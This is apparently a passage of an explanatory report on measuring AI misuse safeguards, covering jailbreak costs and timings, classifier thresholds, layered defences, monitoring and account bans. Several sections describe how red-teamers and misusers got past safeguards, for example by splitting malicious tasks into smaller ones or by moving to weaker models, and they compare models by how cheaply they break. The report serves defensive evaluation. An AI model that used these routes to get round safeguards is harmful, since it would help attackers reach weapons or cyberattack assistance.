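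In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. Many academic attacks depend on gradients, which are calculations of which small changes to an input would most affect a model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or the kind of deliberately misleading inputs that academics study. A security company also gave them about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that its phishing detector was uncertain about. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and those they examined more closely used decades-old tricks.

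This is good evidence that simple methods were common, but it doesn't rule out sophisticated ones, because a successful evasion might never reach an incident database or make a detector uncertain. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove their claim. Their argument remains influential, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for software that detects network intrusions.

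Evidence from chatbots partly supports the critics. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compared the language of jailbreak attempts with that of ordinary chats in a sample of about 104,000 conversations, drawn from 2.2 million. The attempts were hardly more complex by measures such as vocabulary and predictability, and they did not become more complex over time in the one dataset that covered a long enough period.

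But simple attempts may be enough. About a third of the roughly 110,000 conversations that the study classed as jailbreak attempts succeeded. The study counted a toxic message from the user as an attempt and a toxic reply as a success, so a crude joke could count as a jailbreak, while a polite request for help with a weapon would not. The study is therefore weak evidence about the people whom worst-case tests are meant to represent.

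#### What misusers did in 2025 and 2026

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the groups OpenAI had caught were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive capabilities.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One political activist had used stolen access to AI models to run a month-long campaign against European parties and media. Anthropic says such a campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study year, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. The user's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest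 of the score (*r* = 0.28).

These findings show that AI can replace skill in a cyberattack, but the evidence that unskilled people can defeat a strong safeguard is more mixed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, concludes that existing techniques still depend heavily on human strategies and are expensive to scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version of their system, but only with substantial effort and automated tools. Creo and colleagues warn that ordinary users could copy such techniques once experts have developed them. A test with expert attackers therefore also reflects the threat from novices if the experts' method is likely to spread and still works once it has spread.

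Many of the misusers in Anthropic's report found an easier route than breaking the strongest safeguard. One researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked that work on the stronger ones. Anthropic's models refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group, but the safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work into smaller tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misusers may use several companies' models at different stages of an operation. If a better safeguard makes them switch to a rival's model, the prevalence of misuse on the first company's models will fall by more than the total harm does.

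This behaviour fits the critics' view that attackers choose the method that takes the least money and effort, but it is a poor reason to rely on averages. Someone who is refused by one model and moves to an easier task or a weaker model is adapting to the defence. A realistic test would give its attackers the same options and count the time they spend. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning and found that only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort. Many papers counted queries to the model instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first.

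## How much time and money does it take to break current safeguards?

A skilled attacker with enough time can probably get past the safeguards of any current model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. If so, a test that allows enough attempts will produce an attack success rate near 100% for every model, whether it takes ten minutes or a week to break. Evaluators have therefore begun to measure how much effort a successful attack takes.

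*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who asks two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models a 100% attack success rate. Cryptographers avoid this problem by estimating a system's work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. A cipher that would take a trillion years to break is secure in practice.

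### Hours, queries, computing and dollars

Evaluators of AI safeguards use four main measures of effort, and each omits something that a real attacker would have to pay for.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | Time a skilled person needs to find a working technique | Computing, and differences in skill |
| Queries | Messages sent to the model | Thinking time, and the cost of each message |
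| Computing cost | Arithmetic done by the model and by the attacker's own software | Human work |
| Dollars per universal jailbreak | Fees for using the model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found | Salaries, and the cost of building the tools |

All four usually describe the time and money needed to find a technique. Once someone publishes a technique, breaking the model takes less of both, unless its developer fixes the weakness.

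### The UK institute's timings

The institute's best-known figures come from two leading models released six months apart. Its red-teamers took about 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours to get past the second's. They used an already public attack on the first model but had to develop a new universal jailbreak for the second. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar one.

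This roughly 40-fold increase is based on only two timings, and luck affects how long any search takes. If search times vary like waiting times for random events, a single seven-hour search is compatible with a true average from about 2 to 280 hours. On the same assumption, two equally strong models would produce a gap of 40-fold or more only about 5% of the time. The second model was therefore probably harder to break, but two timings are too few to estimate how much harder.

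The time needed also depends heavily on the provider and the type of harm. In his December 2025 talk, Davies said that one recent model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies also said that models with publicly available weights were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Looking only at the biological misuse figures for the best-defended model would greatly overstate how much safeguards in general had improved.

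More capable models were not much harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness (R² = 0.097). The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to the money and effort companies put into them.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". His team keeps getting better at attacks, so an hour of its work in 2026 may achieve more than an hour did in 2024. If so, safeguards that still take seven hours to break have become stronger, and comparisons across years understate defenders' progress.

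In the institute's 2026 cyberattack tests, a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

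The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. The security vendor Penligent reports this from OpenAI's system card and adds that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. The institute expected further red-teaming to reveal similar jailbreaks.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The research nonprofit FAR.AI published its *AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026 to compare companies' safeguards on the same test. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in over 100 million valid ways. They used these techniques to build the 1,000 random and 500 expert combinations described earlier. A combination counted as universal if its success rate was above 75% in at least one domain.

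Testing every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have been too expensive, so each was first tested on eight requests per domain. Only those that succeeded on at least half were tested on 24 more, and those that passed this second round were tested on all 72 requests in the domain.

Fees for the random search averaged about $58 per universal jailbreak found for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's combinations succeeded far more often, so an expert would need far fewer tries.

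The settings did not favour Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with no universal jailbreaks. In the first stage, Timm and colleagues ran both at medium reasoning and the other two models at high reasoning, and more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. They also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 most technical requests at least once, compared with one each for Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Claude Fable 5.

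The automated judge probably made the models look somewhat safer than they are. Compared with human labels, it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed successes at that rate for every technique, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. The judge missed a third of real successes in biology, its worst domain, and 11% in cyber, its best, so a count of zero is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber. But the misses can't have been spread evenly across techniques, because ten of the expert's combinations passed the threshold in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3.

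#### What does $58 buy?

The technical report for FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard gives $58 as the cost of developing a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. The report doesn't support this, because neither search found a jailbreak that was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

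An average also misrepresents what an attacker would pay, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak. Ten successes that are minor variations on one idea are harder to find than ten unrelated ones, even though the average cost is the same. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first that proves reliable:

**cost ≈ price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates**

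The modelled attacker tests each combination on eight requests, then retests the promising ones on about 100, which is enough to distinguish a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
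| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Grok 4.5's weakest domain differs between the two methods. By the simple average, cyber is its cheapest domain to break, at $24. When Timm and colleagues model a single attacker, breaking cyber costs $206, the most of the four domains that random search broke.

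The modelled cost also depends on the attacker's procedure. Without the cheap screening step, it rises to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini in the same four domains. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the dollar estimates.

All these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software for combining techniques and judging answers, and they exclude the wages of the people who built it. An attacker without such tools might pay much more, or almost nothing if they copied a working jailbreak from a forum. The prices are for detailed, relevant answers, which Timm and colleagues did not check for accuracy.

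An attacker who doesn't mind which model they use can choose the one that is cheapest to break. In chemistry that costs $102, however strong Claude Fable 5's safeguards are. The leaderboard doesn't yet include models with publicly available weights. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that his team has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

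#### Where does the $14,200 come from?

When a search finds nothing, the cost per jailbreak would require dividing by zero. Timm and colleagues instead use the 3/*n* rule: if none of *n* random combinations is universal, then with 95% confidence at most 3 in every *n* are. An attacker would have to try at least *n*/3 on average to find one:

**lower bound ≈ (*n*/3) × cost of testing one combination**

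With 1,000 combinations, the attacker would need to try about 333. If each cost $40 to test, the lower bound on the attacker's cost would be about $13,300. Timm and colleagues' fuller calculation, which also corrects for near-duplicates, gives about $14,200.

Apart from that correction, the bound is a third of what the whole search would cost. A tester who tried ten times as many combinations and still found nothing could publish a bound ten times as high, although the model would be no safer. The bound also cannot rank the models that reach it. Grok 4.5's bound in biology is $14,200, the same as Claude Fable 5's in every domain, and nobody knows how far either model's true cost exceeds that.

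The bound also applies to the average cost, so some attackers would pay less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 combinations were universal, about a quarter of attackers would find one within their first 100 tries, at less than a third of the average cost.

#### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, which requires that no known or easily discovered version of the listed techniques can reliably get practical help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues chose attacks that several developers already defend against in their released products.

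Failing such a test is therefore more informative than passing it. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against attacks that their competitors stop, so better engineering could have prevented the failures. Passing shows only that a model resists the attacks on this list. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. The standard would work well for ruling out weak products, but a government would need a harder test to choose between strong ones.

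### Did the strongest models really hold?

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each model needs a separate search, which would have cost too much across so many combinations. They also note that adaptive attacks are particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop improving. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, yet the UK AI Security Institute had developed one in six hours. They may have tested different versions, since OpenAI changed the safeguards after the institute's test. Still, $14,200 is not a reliable minimum for what an attacker would have to spend on such a model, because six hours of an expert's time could cost much less. In February 2026 the institute also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended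 systems.

Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This is hard to reconcile with the few hours the institute needed, though the institute has specialised in such attacks for years and its timings for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cover only cyber. The gap is another reason to treat expert hours as specific to the team and safeguard tested.

The two evaluators also differ in their forecasts. Davies thinks that defenders are a long way from stopping dedicated attackers, and that those attackers will keep improving. Gleave spent a decade doubting that the problem was solvable, but now thinks that defenders can have the advantage when an attacker needs detailed help over many messages, because the attacker has to keep the model cooperating without triggering a monitor. The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than either forecast, which is that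 good defences greatly increase the time and money that attacks take, but experts can still carry them out.

For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% on chemical weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons. These aren't rates for universal jailbreaks, so we can't use them to extend FAR.AI's ranking. By the repeated-attempt formula, though, a 1.4% chance per attempt could mean a more than 50% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

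### Measuring effort by computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens (words or parts of words), so a 300-token answer from a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 4.2 trillion operations. The total for an attack includes the operations used to run the target, the judge, and any other model the attacker uses.

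A "risk-compute curve" plots the attack success rate against the average computation used per request. Its most useful summary is the amount of computation at which the attack first succeeds on half of the requests. If the attack never reaches that rate within the compute budget, Ehghaghi and colleagues record the amount as infinite, which is less informative than FAR.AI's lower bound.

They tested ten small models with publicly available weights, allowing up to ten steps per request. One attack used gradients, which require access to the model's internal workings, and another used ready-made templates. These are the results for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with computation in trillions of operations:

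| Parameters | Gradient attack: computation to reach 50% | Gradient attack: success after ten steps | Template attack: computation to reach 50% | Template attack: success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The gradient attack took 20 times as much computation to break the largest model as the smallest, but templates took only 2.8 times as much. An attacker with a choice would use the templates, so the 20-fold increase offers little protection.

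Much of that increase also comes from model size rather than safeguards. The largest model has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step costs up to 14 times as much to run. A bigger model that was just as easy to break would still look much more robust on this measure. Comparing models of the same size avoids the problem.

Measuring computation is most helpful where success rates can't distinguish between attacks. Against one model without safety training, all three attacks in the study succeeded on every request within ten steps, but the gradient attack needed 6.4 times as much computation as templates to reach a 50% success rate. In other cases, success rates already showed most of the differences. Extra safety training for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reduced one attack's success rate from 98% to 75%, but raised the gradient attack's from 36% to 67%. Measuring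 computation also showed that the safety-trained model was unevenly protected, with templates needing about five times as much computation to break it for harassment as for cybercrime.

In absolute terms, the attacks took too little time and computing power to deter an attacker. Running the gradient attack on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request, and the template attack took less than 20 seconds per request. The models tested were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the tests left out attacks that adapt to a particular defence.

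Measuring an attack's computation also leaves out the human ingenuity behind it. Gleave says many of the most effective techniques resemble persuading a gullible person, and such a technique might take an expert days to find but almost no computation to use. Ehghaghi and colleagues also count every success equally, whatever the attacker gains from it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to deploy, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*.

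## Which defences does each measure favour?

A company trying to lower prevalence would choose different defences from one trying to lower its attack success rate. The table shows how six common defences usually affect each measure.

| Defence | Prevalence | Precision | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Large reduction, since most people ask plainly | Rarely reported, because a refusal is not a flag | Small reduction against skilled attackers |
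| Blocking classifiers | Reduction in the harms they cover | Falls as the classifier gets stricter | Often the largest reduction |
| Monitoring after the fact | None until the company acts on it | High if people check the flags | None |
| Account bans | Reduction if a few accounts cause much of the misuse | High if people review each case | None if testers keep their accounts |
| Identity checks | Reduction if they deter misusers | Fewer wrongful blocks for approved users | None if testers start with access |
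| Rapid repair of known jailbreaks | Small unless the jailbreak had spread | May fall slightly | Large reduction for the known jailbreak, uncertain for new ones |

### Refusal training

Refusal training works best against plainly worded requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, an August 2026 study, tested Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. With no other safeguard, the model gave harmful answers to 7% of harmful requests as written, but to 74% after an automated attack adapted them. If nearly everyone asked plainly, prevalence would be low, even though a red team would find the model easy to break.

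Stronger training can reduce both figures, but it also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. The same attack succeeded only 15% of the time against Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. But Llama-2 also refused half of a set of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, while Vicuna refused 8%. Precision doesn't reflect these refusals, because nobody counts them as enforcement.

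### Where should a company set the threshold?

A classifier scores each conversation, and the company blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful conversations but also blocks more acceptable ones. Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations about biology, and users seek prohibited help in 100 of them. All figures in this example, including the red team's results, are invented.

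| Block scores above | Harmful conversations blocked | Acceptable conversations blocked | Precision | Recall | Red team's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 20 | 75% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 400 | 18% | 85% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 98 | 5,000 | 2% | 98% | 10% |

A team judged on precision would choose 0.9, because precision does not count the 40 harmful conversations that get through. A team judged on attack success would choose 0.1 or lower, because attack success does not count the 5,000 people the classifier wrongly blocks. A team judged on prevalence would also prefer 0.1 to 0.5, but the improvement is only 13 conversations in 100,000, which a random sample could easily miss.

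A company could instead compare the costs of the two errors. If the score is the true probability *p* that a conversation is harmful, blocking is worthwhile when *p* times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − *p*) times the cost of a wrongful block. The threshold is therefore:

***p* = cost of a wrongful block / (cost of a wrongful block + cost of a miss)**

If missing harmful content is as bad as blocking harmless content, the company should block anything more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, it should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. A company that sets the same precision target for weapons and insults will therefore have the wrong target for at least one of them.

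This calculation no longer holds when attackers find harmful requests that score low. But a stricter classifier can still make an attack less useful, because the methods that get past it often make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two such methods. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other.

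Some classifiers seem to avoid the trade-off, at least in testing. Anthropic's *nuclear safeguards for ai* describes a classifier that caught almost 95% of harmful synthetic conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Harmful conversations are so rare in real traffic that the classifier's precision there would depend on false positives too uncommon to appear in such a test.

### Anthropic's safety margin

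Anthropic makes some classifiers block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than for earlier models.

The classifiers sort requests into four categories. Anthropic intends to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as writing code that exploits a vulnerability. It wants to allow benign uses, such as debugging. The safety margin falls mostly on low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic says it expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them.

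The precision of such a classifier depends on whether blocks in the safety margin count as mistakes. Suppose it blocks 1,000 requests, of which 300 are prohibited or high-risk, 500 are low-risk dual uses and 200 are benign. Precision is 30% if only the first group counts as correct, but 80% if the low-risk blocks, which the company intended, also count. Readers need to know which definition the company used to interpret its precision figure.

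A wide margin also inconveniences many legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If nearly all the removed blocks were mistakes, precision would have risen almost sevenfold. But only a new round of red-teaming could show whether the change also made attacks easier.

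### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's main defence against universal jailbreaks began with a written list of permitted and restricted content, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic had language models use the list to write training examples of both kinds, then translated and rephrased the examples to vary them. Anthropic trained one classifier to check the user's request and another to score the answer as the model writes it. If the score passes a threshold, the answer stops partway through.

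Anthropic set the first prototype to be as hard to break as possible. It invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, for an estimated total of 3,000 hours or more. Nobody got answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

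For the next version, which covered only chemical weapons, Anthropic searched for the thresholds that stopped the most jailbreaks while keeping extra refusals below fixed limits, such as 0.5 percentage points on a public set of multi-turn conversations. This method is sensible because it doesn't let either measure become arbitrarily bad in order to improve the other.

Automatically generated jailbreaks that differed from the training examples succeeded 86% of the time against refusal training alone and under 5% of the time against the system. The system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing. When Anthropic applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%, so wider coverage probably caused many more wrongful refusals.

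Some people still found universal jailbreaks for classifiers of this kind. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight, after an estimated average of 50 hours each.

#### The 2026 successor

In the first of three changes, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate check on the request with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and answer together. This made the system harder to fool but increased the computation it needed by half.

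Second, Anthropic added a classifier that uses less compute to check everything and passes only suspicious conversations to the more compute-intensive one. Its *next generation constitutional classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager. The first classifier can have a high false-positive rate because a false alarm only triggers a second check, which the user never notices.

Third, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines their scores.

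The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is a technique that got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
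| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system uses about 1/40 as much compute as the exchange classifier, which makes it much more practical. The evidence that it is also the hardest to break is weaker. If it were only as strong as the first system, 198,000 attempts would have yielded 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The last three systems are too close to rank, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

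### When do extra layers help?

A second defence adds protection only if it stops attacks that get past the first. Suppose the two defences let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same attacks, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. The share that gets past both is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two defences each let through 20% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 4% of attacks get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both. If they always fail on the same attacks, the figure is 20%, and the second defence adds nothing.

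*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven defences around Vicuna on 100 harmful requests, repeating the attack three times. With each defence in place alone, an adaptive attack succeeded at these rates:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Five of the seven defences, separately | 72–75% |
| Voting over slightly altered copies of the request | 65% |
| Guard model, a separate classifier that checks requests and answers | 3% |

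One of the five weak defences was a probe that blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the 300 adapted ones. It would score well on ordinary traffic, where few people adapt their requests. Combining it with another defence that also lets every adapted request through would add no protection against those requests.

Without the guard model, the other six defences together let 57% of attacks succeed, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. The separate tests would have predicted 47%, the share of requests that had beaten all six defences individually. Companies therefore can't work out how strong a combined system is by testing each part alone.

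Much of the overlap between the weaker defences' failures arose because some requests were easy to get the model to answer, whatever surrounded them. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the association between the failures. The study found no evidence that particular pairs of defences shared a special weakness.

The guard model's result also depended on the attack. A second kind of automated attack, which used about a thirtieth as many tries as the first, succeeded 22% of the time with no defence and 19% of the time against the guard model. The guard model reduced success by 71 percentage points against the first attack but by only about three against the second. A company that tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the guard model's protection.

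Using all seven defences together reduced the first attack's success rate to 2%, statistically indistinguishable from the 3% with the guard model alone. But the full set refused 83% of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, while the guard model alone refused 26%. These rates don't apply directly to a commercial chatbot, because the study used small, older models and single messages. Ordinary requests are also much easier to recognise as harmless than the ones tested.

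Layers can work well together when they make different mistakes. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests on recorded jailbreaks, the probe and the larger classifier agreed less often than two ordinary classifiers did, and combining them stopped more attacks than using either alone. Evidence like this is a better reason to add a layer than a difference in design.

### Repairing known jailbreaks

After learning of a jailbreak, a company can also train its classifiers on it. To test this, Anthropic divided about 16,000 red-team prompts by date and used language models to write variations on the earlier half. Training on these variations cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days.

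The repair also raised the classifier's false-positive rate on difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic suggested that more harmless examples in training would help. The success rate of 0.53% may be too low, because people wrote the later prompts before the repaired classifier existed and so could not adapt them to it.

Anthropic made a similar repair after withdrawing Fable 5 in June 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier blocked the technique that had prompted the withdrawal in over 99% of cases. That figure measures resistance to one known technique, so it can't show how long an attacker would need to find another.

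For judging rapid repair, the share of time a model is vulnerable is more useful than its attack success rate on one day. In 2025 Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its weapons safeguards would be available for at most one day in every five to ten. A red team testing on one of those days would find a serious failure, but a team testing a day later might find nothing, so neither result would describe the whole period. A jailbreak that its finder kept private might last much longer.

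### Monitoring after the fact

A system that detects misuse but lets the answer through gets no credit on blocking tests. Yet delayed monitoring can use slower and more powerful classifiers, because nobody is waiting for an answer, and it doesn't reveal to an attacker which attempts triggered it.

It can also examine conversations that other safeguards missed. Anthropic discovered that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company then used Claude Sonnet 5 to check the human messages. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how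 many harmful transcripts the model failed to flag.

#### Self-assessment

In October 2026 Anthropic described a way to monitor every conversation with less computation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation immediately after it answers. They add a short instruction for Claude to judge whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

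On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%, which would mean about a million wrongly flagged conversations a day on the hypothetical service with 100 million daily conversations. That rate would be far too high for blocking conversations, but it is more acceptable for deciding which accounts to examine.

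**The 78% figure measures agreement with a stronger classifier, so it isn't recall.** Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier flags 600 of them. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 468. It could also flag any number of the 400 that the stronger classifier missed, so its recall could be anywhere from 47% to 87%.

Recall against an adaptive attacker could be lower still, because the attacker looks for conversations that both classifiers miss. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that Claude learned from a stronger model's examples how to assess conversations. Claude may therefore have learned to miss some of the same things as that model.

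The same report says that using self-assessment to block attacks live reduced their success rate only from 79% to 54%, which means it stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Stopping 78% of them would have reduced the success rate to about 17%. The report attributes the poor result to feedback, since attackers who can tell when a message is blocked can keep changing it until it gets through. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background.

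### Bans and identity checks

Monitoring works better when a company combines the flags on each account. Suppose a monitor flags 32% of a misuser's harmful conversations and 1% of an innocent user's conversations. If each has 20 such conversations and the company reviews any account with at least three flags, it will review about 98% of misusers and 0.1% of innocent users. Repeated attempts help the defender here because each one is another chance to detect the attacker.

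The calculation assumes that the flags are independent, but a virologist might trigger the monitor every day for good reasons, and an attacker with a technique that reliably fools it might never trigger it. People therefore need to review the accounts before banning anyone.

Banning a heavy misuser can greatly reduce prevalence. Anthropic groups self-assessment flags by customer every night, according to 凤凰网, and once found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. This discovery would not improve Anthropic's score on a blocking test.

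Red-teaming may also exaggerate what real attackers can do if testers keep their accounts no matter how often they trigger an alarm. In the first Constitutional Classifiers test, Anthropic counted participants as active only if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. In the later public challenge, people needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automated grader to answer the sixth question. A real attacker would not have that grader and might lose the account long before finishing. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring on bug bounty testers to see how many it would identify, which would help measure how much red-teaming exaggerates the threat.

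Identity checks make bans harder to evade and can reduce false positives. Anthropic exempts some users from its weapons classifiers after checking their organisation, their security and their compliance with its policies. This lets approved researchers work while the classifiers stay strict for everyone else. But an attacker may steal an approved user's account or get a job that gives them access. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that one of its contractors could probably have hired a malicious person before April 2026.

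Detection and bans work best when an attacker needs help for a long time. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report focused on people who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop a weapon, which would give the company many chances to notice them. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker when a little help would be enough. Someone who got a complete plan in one session could carry it out without using the model again, so a later ban would not stop them.

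## What do AI companies publish about their safeguards?

AI companies report on their safeguards mainly in system cards and on transparency pages. A system card, which some companies call a model card, gives a model's test results at release. Most of its safeguard figures come from harmful requests that testers wrote or attacks they ran. A transparency page covers what the company did once people were using its products, such as how many accounts it banned. Prevalence seldom appears in either. The production rates OpenAI published for its GPT-5 models are the closest equivalent to Meta's figures for Facebook.

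### Comparing system cards

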